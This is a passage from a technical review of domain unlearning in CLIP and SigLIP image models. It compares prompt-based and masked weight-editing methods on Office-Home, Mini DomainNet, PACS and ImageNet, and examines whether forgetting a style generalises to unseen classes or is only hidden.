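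Methods that change the encoder's internal processing have more scope to make a model fail on one style only, and on one dataset the plain losses work almost as well without the full method's extra components. The table compares the plain losses with the full method when there is one forget domain. The ImageNet rows treat ImageNet's photographs and ImageNet-Sketch as two domains. SigLIP is the predecessor of SigLIP 2.

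| Model and dataset | Plain: retain accuracy | Plain: forget error | Plain: combined | Full: retain accuracy | Full: forget error | Full: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Office-Home | 79.96 | 39.88 | 52.59 | 77.93 | 64.34 | 69.96 |
| CLIP, Mini DomainNet | 85.15 | 49.40 | 62.07 | 78.32 | 73.06 | 75.56 |
| CLIP, ImageNet | 61.23 | 96.43 | 74.66 | 64.13 | 96.73 | 77.02 |
| SigLIP, ImageNet | 60.32 | 41.23 | 48.98 | 48.42 | 98.71 | 64.97 |

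On ImageNet, CLIP trained with the plain losses recognised fewer than 4% of the images in the forget domain. Photographs and sketches of the same objects are supposed to be entangled, yet the model learned to fail on one and still recognise the other without a loss term to separate them. If entanglement generally prevented domain unlearning, the plain losses should have failed here too. LP++ scored only 50.69 on the same task, so the success seems to depend on changing the encoder.

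Several things could make ImageNet easier. Its sketches are all black and white, so the style is unusually easy to detect. It has only two domains, whereas on Office-Home the model has to forget one style and keep three others, some of them similar. With 1,000 classes, eight images per class also give the model far more examples of each style. These explanations are uncertain, though, because the plain losses failed on the same images with SigLIP. The full method did make SigLIP forget, but its retain accuracy fell by 15 points from the original 63.3%. Perhaps the settings that suited CLIP didn't suit SigLIP.

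The rise in the domain classifier's accuracy to 79.43% doesn't settle the question either, because the starting figure probably came from an untrained classifier. The method may have made the encoder use the domain, by closing something like the gate in the four-image example, without making the domains any easier to tell apart. Kawamura and colleagues' attention maps fit this idea. After the model had learned to forget real photographs, its attention to the object weakened or disappeared in those images but remained in the drawings.

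A rerun by Udupa and colleagues gives another reason to doubt that separating domains is essential. Using OpenCLIP, they compared Kawamura and colleagues' method with a simpler one that lowers the classification loss on retain images and raises it on forget images. The simpler method changes the encoder's own weights, but only selected ones. For each weight $i$, the researchers average the squared gradient of the loss over forget images, $F_f(i)$, and over retain images, $F_r(i)$, and change the weight only if

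$$\frac{F_f(i)-F_r(i)}{F_f(i)+F_r(i)}>0.3$$

The forget images have to be almost twice as sensitive to that weight as the retain images. No part of the loss pushes domains apart.

On Office-Home, Kawamura and colleagues' prompt method, which separates domains, left 36.4% accuracy in the forget domain, very close to the original result. The simpler method, which changes selected weights, left 31.3%. The figures were 27.9% and 18.0% on Mini DomainNet, and 72.5% and 41.0% on PACS, where the prompt method hardly worked. The prompt method kept two to four points more retain accuracy on the two larger datasets, but less on PACS. Selecting the right weights therefore seems to work at least as well as separating the domains. Kawamura and colleagues had warned against changing CLIP's weights because retain accuracy fell to 2% when they tried it, but they had not selected weights in this way. Both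 methods also lowered accuracy on ImageNet, which includes many objects absent from the unlearning, and the prompt method lowered it much more.

### Unlearning compared with a detector

The closest test of the advertisement case uses seven vehicle classes from Mini DomainNet, including car, bus and tractor. Kawamura and colleagues trained CLIP to retain the real domain and forget clipart, paintings and sketches. The table compares their results with an estimate for unmodified CLIP combined with a detector that rejects drawings. The detector is one of Mayilvahanan and colleagues' classifiers at its default setting. On DomainNet images, it caught 93% of the clipart, 92% of the paintings and 98% of the sketches, and wrongly rejected 3% of the natural images. The last column is CLIP's usual accuracy in each domain multiplied by the share of images that get past the detector. All figures in the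 table are percentages of images that still receive the correct label.

| Domain | Plain losses, vehicles | Full method, vehicles | CLIP with a detector, all classes (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipart | 31.3 | 22.4 | 5.6 |
| Painting | 34.3 | 21.4 | 6.2 |
| Sketch | 16.0 | 14.3 | 1.5 |
| Real | 82.5 | 84.4 | 85.3 |

On these figures, the detector lets through far fewer drawings and loses no more real images. The comparison is rough because it assumes that the detector's mistakes are unrelated to CLIP's and compares seven vehicle classes with all 126. The detector also had the advantage of a larger CLIP encoder and 13,000 labelled web images. On web images, which are messier than DomainNet's, it missed 20% of the renditions. Even at that rate, only about 16% of the drawings would still get the right label, no worse than the average for unlearning.

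Kawamura and colleagues' test also can't show how much the model forgot about vehicles, because the accuracies they give for "before unlearning" match those for all 126 classes in another of their tables to two decimal places. If CLIP started out about as good at vehicles as at other objects, the plain losses produced most of the effect. The test images also don't resemble the view from a car. They show a vehicle as the main subject, whereas a billboard is a small part of a street scene that is otherwise a photograph. A detector that judged the picture as a whole would have the same trouble with such a scene.

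Mishra and colleagues' own method shows how close unlearning can come to a detector. For the classes it should forget, it collects text embeddings and synthetic image embeddings, finds a set of perpendicular unit vectors $U$ that spans them, and removes those directions from CLIP's final projection:

$$W'=W(I-UU^{\top})$$

Accuracy on the chosen clipart classes fell from 96.0% to 4.5%, while accuracy on the other styles barely changed. The other styles kept their accuracy because the program uses $W'$ only for images from the forget domain and the original $W$ for everything else. Outside an experiment, a system would first have to identify the domain of each new image, and a system that can do that could reject the clipart images instead.

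Unlearning would be better than a separate detector for keeping other people from using an ability, because anyone who has the model can switch the detector off. Kawamura and colleagues mention information leakage as one motive for unlearning, but their method offers little protection against it because CLIP's original weights stay frozen and deleting the prompts restores the original model. Udupa and colleagues change the weights themselves, which at least leaves no separate part to delete.

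Both remedies depend on someone deciding which images count as drawings. Kawamura and colleagues' method assumes a domain label for every training image and forgets much less when some are missing. With three forget domains on Office-Home, forget error was 80.8% with all the labels, 52.7% with 30% of them missing and 37.0% with 70% missing. Using a classifier to predict the missing labels raised the last two figures to 56.0% and 50.0%. A shortage of images does less harm. With one forget domain, cutting the art and clipart samples from eight to one lowered forget error by only five points. A detector also needs domain labels, but it doesn't need labels for what the pictures show.

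## Whether forgetting a style carries over to other objects

Kawamura and colleagues tested their unlearning method on new images of the same classes they had used for unlearning. Udupa and colleagues object that a model could pass such a test without having forgotten the style. It might fail on sketches of every class used for unlearning and still recognise a sketched dinosaur. A developer can't collect drawings of everything an advertiser might put on a billboard. Udupa and colleagues also give a medical example. The web images used to train models probably include textbook diagrams as well as real scans, and nobody could supply diagrams of every rare disease to make a model forget diagrams in general.

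Forgetting a style across objects is compositional generalisation in reverse. Kempf and colleagues' models learned to recognise doodles of 330 classes but still failed on doodles of 15 others, so we shouldn't assume that forgetting spreads to new classes either. Forgetting seems to spread more easily between styles. Ahmed and colleagues trained a classifier to forget sketched lions, and its error on lions across the styles reached 98%, helped by a loss term designed to spread the forgetting. Styles share class directions, so disrupting the "lion" direction in one style easily affects lions in the others. To forget a whole style, the model must also forget it for other classes, such as scissors, which have much less in common with lions.

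Kawamura and colleagues ran one small test of this kind, removing three of Office-Home's 65 classes from the art and clipart training images. Average forget error fell from 64.3% to 58.7%. Three classes are too few to account for a drop that size, even if the model had forgotten nothing about them, so the result is weak evidence on whether forgetting carries over.

### Unlearning with some of the classes

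Udupa and colleagues vary the share of classes that appear in the unlearning images from 25% to 100%. They use eight images per class in each domain and then test on all the classes. At 25%, unlearning on Mini DomainNet uses about 32 of the 126 classes. The model should then fail on all 126 classes in the forget domain and still recognise all 126 in the other domains.

The prompt method of Kawamura and colleagues does badly on this test, but the problem is different from the one raised in the objection. Accuracy in the forget domain was 27.86% when every class was available for unlearning, and only 14.64% when a quarter of them were. But accuracy in the styles the method was supposed to keep fell from 81.48% to 24.45%.

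Udupa and colleagues blame the loss term that pushes the domains' average embeddings apart, because those averages come only from the classes in the unlearning images. Suppose an embedding has two numbers. The first is positive for red things and negative for green things, and the second gives the style. Photographed apples are at (1, 0.3), and sketched apples are at (0, −0.3) because the pencil sketches have no colour. The difference between the averages is (1, 0.6). If unlearning uses only apples and pushes all photographs along this difference, the apples move to (2, 0.9) and still look red. But a photographed lime moves from (−0.6, 0.3) to (0.4, 0.9), and the model now calls it a tomato because its first number has become positive.

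If the unlearning images had included limes, with the sketched ones also at (0, −0.3), the difference would have been (0.2, 0.6). The lime would have moved to (−0.4, 0.9), still on the green side. The problem arises because drawing changes apples and limes differently. If it changed every class by the same amount, one class would be enough to find the right direction.

This could happen, since Zeng and colleagues found that the shift between styles varies by class. But Udupa and colleagues don't measure the displacement, and their description of it as a single shift of the whole space can't be quite right, because adding the same vector to photographs and sketches would leave them as far apart as before.

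Their accuracies suggest a simpler explanation, that the model nearly always answers with a class it saw during unlearning. At class fractions of 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, the prompt method's retain accuracy was 24%, 49%, 67% and 81% on Mini DomainNet, and 28%, 49%, 68% and 80% on Office-Home. This is roughly what we'd expect from such a model. The retain loss rewards only the class names seen during unlearning, so the model could learn never to give the others, much as Kempf and colleagues' models learned that a sketch is never a penguin.

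A bias towards familiar names would also lower accuracy in the forget domain, so the 14.64% is poor evidence that the model forgot the style. Counting which labels the model gives to unseen classes would test for this bias directly. On PACS, with a class fraction of 25%, the prompt method did the opposite of what it should, recognising 65% of images in the forget domain and 29% in the retain domains.

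### Selecting weights and scattering images

Udupa and colleagues have two methods that edit the image encoder's weights. The simpler one, which this report calls masked gradient ascent, was described in the previous section. It changes only the weights that are much more sensitive to forget images than to retain images. It selects them using their average squared gradients, which form the diagonal of the empirical Fisher information matrix, a standard estimate of how sensitive a model is to each weight. The program computes these averages once, from ten batches of images, and the resulting mask stays fixed.

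Both sets of images show the same classes, so a weight that helps detect the outline of a dog should matter for both and stay unchanged, while a weight that responds to pencil lines should matter mainly for the sketches.

With few classes, masked gradient ascent forgets too little. Udupa and colleagues think it makes the smallest change that gets the training images wrong and leaves the rest of the style intact. Their full method adds two loss terms. Write $s$ for cosine similarity and $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$. Let $r$ and $r^+$ be two retain images of one class, and $f$ a forget image of the same class. The first term protects the retain images:

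$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{protect}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(r,r^+)-s(r,f)\,]\big)$$

It is lower when a photographed dog is more similar to another photographed dog than to a sketched one. The second term scatters the forget images among other classes:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{scatter}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,\max_{r'}s(f,r')-m\,]\big)$$

Here $r'$ runs over retain images of every other class, and $m$ is a margin. For each sketch of a dog, the program finds the most similar photograph from another class, perhaps a wolf, and pulls the sketch towards it.

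Udupa and colleagues chose this form to make the pull proportional to an image's distance from where it should be, but with their setting of $\beta=0.1$, the pull hardly varies. Two cosine similarities differ by at most 2, so in the first term the input to $\sigma$ stays between −0.2 and 0.2, and the slope of the loss stays between 0.045 and 0.055. The second term is nearly as flat, so it keeps pulling a sketched dog towards the wolves at almost full strength even after the sketch has reached them.

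Choosing the most similar wrong class could defeat the purpose of forgetting in the driving example. The wrong classes whose photographs most resemble an illustrated car are likely to be pickup trucks and buses. If the model then labels the drawing "bus", the test counts the drawing as forgotten, but a vehicle that brakes for drawn cars would presumably brake for drawn buses too.

The table gives accuracies in per cent with one forget domain, averaged over the choice of domain. A better method has lower forget accuracy and higher retain accuracy.

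| Dataset | Class fraction | Prompts: forget | Prompts: retain | Masked ascent: forget | Masked ascent: retain | With scattering: forget | With scattering: retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini DomainNet | 25% | 14.64 | 24.45 | 55.58 | 77.72 | 34.04 | 74.97 |
| Mini DomainNet | 50% | 19.68 | 49.25 | 27.98 | 77.08 | 20.06 | 75.39 |
| Mini DomainNet | 100% | 27.86 | 81.48 | 18.02 | 77.77 | 14.44 | 76.84 |
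| Office-Home | 25% | 21.97 | 27.61 | 59.54 | 65.65 | 53.33 | 63.24 |
| Office-Home | 100% | 36.37 | 80.36 | 31.31 | 77.90 | 24.61 | 75.45 |
| PACS | 25% | 64.97 | 28.65 | 78.64 | 90.02 | 76.09 | 90.39 |
| PACS | 100% | 72.48 | 93.16 | 41.01 | 95.60 | 38.35 | 95.64 |

The objection does apply to the two methods that edit weights, which forget much less when given fewer classes. The two extra loss terms help most in that case. On Mini DomainNet, they raise the combined score from 56.5 to 70.2 when the method is given 25% of the classes, but only from 79.8 to 81.0 when it is given all of them.

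### How much forgetting reaches the unseen classes

All these accuracies pool the classes used for unlearning with the ones held out. Neither the main text nor the appendix reports the unseen classes alone, although the paper's argument is about them. We can make a rough estimate by assuming that the method forgets its training classes as thoroughly as it does when it sees every class. On Mini DomainNet at a class fraction of 25%, the scattering method's accuracy on unseen classes in the forget domain would then be

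$$\frac{34.04-0.25\times14.44}{0.75}\approx 41\%$$

The same calculation gives about 63% for Office-Home and about 90% for PACS. In the studies already described, unmodified CLIP averages about 80% on Mini DomainNet, 74% on Office-Home and 96% on PACS. Udupa and colleagues use OpenCLIP, whose accuracy before forgetting may differ somewhat from these averages. On these estimates, roughly half of the forgetting carries over on Mini DomainNet, little on Office-Home, and almost none on PACS.

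The number of classes used in training may matter more than the fraction. A quarter of the classes in Mini DomainNet is about 32, but a quarter of those in PACS is only one or two. If a model is trained to fail only on sketched dogs and guitars, almost nothing in its training indicates that it should fail on sketches of other objects too.

The best evidence that a style can be forgotten for new objects is in the appendix, which repeats the Mini DomainNet experiment with a larger encoder, ViT-L/14. After unlearning with half the classes, the scattering method recognised 8.4% of all sketches and kept 80.7% accuracy in the other styles. This means it recognised at most about 17% of sketches from the unseen classes, even if it recognised none from the seen ones. Real photographs were harder to forget. The method recognised 29.4% of them after unlearning with half the classes and 12.1% after unlearning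 with all of them, which implies that it recognised around 47% of photographs from the unseen classes.

The researchers chose the margin $m$ and the weight of the new loss terms by validation, but don't specify whether the validation images included the unseen classes. If they did, those classes weren't entirely held out, and all these results could look better than they should.

### Damage to photographs of other things

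Udupa and colleagues write that restricting updates to the masked weights "mathematically guarantees" that the model keeps its knowledge of unseen classes. They offer no proof, and their own test contradicts the claim. After unlearning a style on Mini DomainNet, they measured accuracy on ImageNet's validation images. Nearly all of these are photographs, a style the model should have kept. The original model scored 63.38%.

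| Style forgotten | Prompts | Masked ascent | With scattering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipart | 36.73 | 54.11 | 57.33 |
| Painting | 28.45 | 51.76 | 49.30 |
| Sketch | 39.42 | 46.87 | 48.82 |

When the scattering method made the model forget paintings, accuracy on ImageNet fell by 14 points. This is far less than the 35-point drop with the prompt method, but still serious for a driving system. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, accuracy fell from 62.0% to 52.3%. When the model was made to forget sketches instead, accuracy on CIFAR-100 was slightly higher with the prompt method (57.0%) than with the scattering method (56.2%).

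The mask couldn't have guaranteed anything, because the weights it selects matter more to the forget images but can also matter to the retain images. A weight at the threshold of 0.3 has an average squared gradient 1.86 times as large on forget images as on retain images. The typical effect of a small weight change on the loss is proportional to the square root of that average, so the effect on retain images is still 73% of the effect on forget images. The estimate of which weights matter also uses only classes in the unlearning images. It treats each weight separately too, which Udupa and colleagues mention as a limitation.

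An average over a thousand ImageNet classes may also hide where the damage is. Ha, Park and Yoon (2025), in *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, studied classifiers that had forgotten a whole class. With many unlearning methods, the classifiers kept their overall accuracy on the other classes but lost more accuracy on the images most similar to the forgotten class. The equivalent test for styles would measure accuracy on the photographs that look most like paintings. *Targeted Forgetting of Image Subgroups in CLIP Models* (2025), which includes a setting for forgetting a style, already tested the altered model on datasets not used in the unlearning, including photographs of food and everyday objects.

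### Are the prompts part of the problem?

Masked gradient ascent has no loss that separates domains, yet when every class was available, it had a higher combined score than the prompt method on all three datasets. It scored 73.01 against 71.02 on Office-Home, 79.82 against 76.53 on Mini DomainNet, and 72.96 against 42.49 on PACS.

Kawamura and colleagues' plain version is an even closer comparison, because it also has no domain-separating loss. It scored 52.59 on Office-Home and 62.07 on Mini DomainNet, about 20 and 18 points below masked gradient ascent. The two papers use different starting models, but that probably doesn't explain the gap, because the full prompt method scores almost the same in both. Part of what looked like entanglement may be a limitation of prompts.

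There is a plausible reason why prompts would be limited. In an attention layer, each patch of the image takes a weighted average of information from the other patches. If $o$ is that average and the patch gives a share $\alpha$ of its attention to a prompt that contributes $v$, the new output is

$$o'=(1-\alpha)\,o+\alpha v$$

The prompt can shrink what a layer already computes and add something to it, but it can't change which patches attend to which within that layer. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) calls this a severe limitation in language models, but notes that the added part varies with the input. A prompt could therefore affect pencil lines more strongly than fur. Its effects also build up across layers, and Kawamura and colleagues put prompts in nine. Editing the weights directly allows more kinds of change than prompting does.

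The forget losses also differ, which may explain some of the gap. Kawamura and colleagues train the model to be uncertain about the class of each drawing. Gradient ascent only makes the right class less likely, so a model can satisfy it by giving every drawing the same wrong label. Training prompts by gradient ascent, or masked weights with Kawamura and colleagues' loss, would separate the effect of the loss from the effect of which parameters are trained.

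It is also unclear how much the mask helps. Kawamura and colleagues trained the weights without one and ended with 2% retain accuracy, but they compared this with the wrong figures, because the row for prompts in their Office-Home table repeats their DomainNet results. Udupa and colleagues don't report results for their method without the mask. They used a very low learning rate and only ten passes through the data, which might have prevented a collapse even without it.

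Editing weights does not always work better than the prompt method. On Mini DomainNet, with three styles to forget and one to keep, the prompt method scored 80.02 when trained on every class, compared with 76.61 for masked gradient ascent and 78.86 when scattering was added. The two weight-editing methods forgot more, but their accuracy in the remaining style was only 63% and 67%, compared with 77% for the prompt method.

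### Removed or only hidden

A model that mislabels sketched dogs may still distinguish them from sketched cats internally. This matters if the aim is to keep other people from using that ability, but it hardly matters to a driving system, which acts on the label.

Studies of class unlearning show that a classifier's final label can be misleading. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, made classifiers forget one of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, then fitted a linear probe to their features. After a method called SalUn, the classifier never gave the right label for the forgotten class, but the probe was right 92.6% of the time, compared with 94.0% when fitted to the original model's features. The features had barely changed, but the final layer no longer matched them.

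Probe accuracy also has to be compared with a baseline. When Gao and colleagues retrained a model without the forgotten class, a probe still recognised that class 77.4% of the time, because features learned from other objects are useful for new ones. Another method, NegGrad+, had a probe accuracy of 67.1%, which is below this baseline and so is not evidence of hidden knowledge. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) reports a probe accuracy of 74.7% for a method that had reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero. By Gao and colleagues' baseline, that would not be evidence of hidden knowledge either, although the two set-ups may not be strictly comparable.

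*Machine Unlearning in Hyperbolic vs. Euclidean Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) found that, in models trained on image-text pairs, unlearning broke the link between images of a forgotten concept and the text, but the images remained linearly separable.

Relearning tests measure how easily a model regains the ability. Ha and colleagues average the features of a few images from the forgotten class and use the result as that class's new weights in the final layer. In CLIP, this would mean replacing the text embedding of "dog" with the average embedding of a few sketched dogs. Their method restored much of the lost accuracy, sometimes from a single image. Ordinary fine-tuning on a few examples mostly failed to do so, so one failed attempt at relearning doesn't prove that the ability was removed. In ten tests in *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026), a model had at most 28% accuracy on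 the forgotten class after unlearning and at least 92% after relearning.

Ha and colleagues' defence spreads the forgotten images of a class apart, so that their average is no longer useful. Udupa and colleagues' scattering term has a similar aim but may not have the same effect. If most sketched dogs look like wolves, the term will move them together towards the wolves, where they could still form a separate group that a new classifier could pick out.

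Some restoration tests are too easy to pass to count as evidence of hidden knowledge. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, copied features for the forgotten class from the original model into the unlearned one, amplifying the difference tenfold. With most of the 12 unlearning methods they tested, the model could then recognise the class again. So could a model that they had retrained from a general pre-trained network without the forgotten class, whose recognition of it rose from 0% to over 95% on CIFAR-10. The result shows that the later layers can still use those features when they are supplied, but not that the unlearned model was still computing them.

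Lu and Ji (2026), in *Association Restoration Test*, avoid this by amplifying only what is already in the model's features. Their classifiers had learned to associate, for example, water birds with watery backgrounds. Within each class, Lu and Ji find the direction that separates the two backgrounds, triple each image's component along it, and rerun the original final layer. The old mistakes returned with several methods that had seemed to break the association. They did not return with other methods, even though a probe could still read the background from the features.

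Researchers could test domain unlearning in a similar way, by moving a sketch's features towards those of photographs, without changing anything else, and checking whether the model labels the sketch correctly again. If it did, the model would still be recognising the object and using the style to decide whether to give the right label.

None of these studies made a model forget a style. In *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026) survey Kawamura and colleagues' method but don't include it in their relearning tests. Those tests concern a chatbot's memory of celebrities' faces. They conclude that current methods often hide knowledge instead of removing it. Udupa and colleagues report neither a probe nor a relearning test for their method.

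Such a test needs a model that never learned the style. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?*, compare unlearned classifiers with ones retrained without the deleted data. They prove that two models can give identical outputs but diverge after one more training step, because their features differ. Retraining CLIP for every style would be very expensive, but Mayilvahanan and colleagues have already trained CLIP models on photographs with almost no drawings or paintings. One could use labelled sketches to fit the same type of linear classifier to the features of a photo-only model and to those of a model of the same size and training that had unlearned all artwork. If the unlearned model's features gave much better accuracy, it would still have some of what it had learned from artwork. The photo-only model recognises nearly 18% of renditions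 even without a classifier fitted to sketches, so successful unlearning wouldn't mean reducing accuracy to zero.
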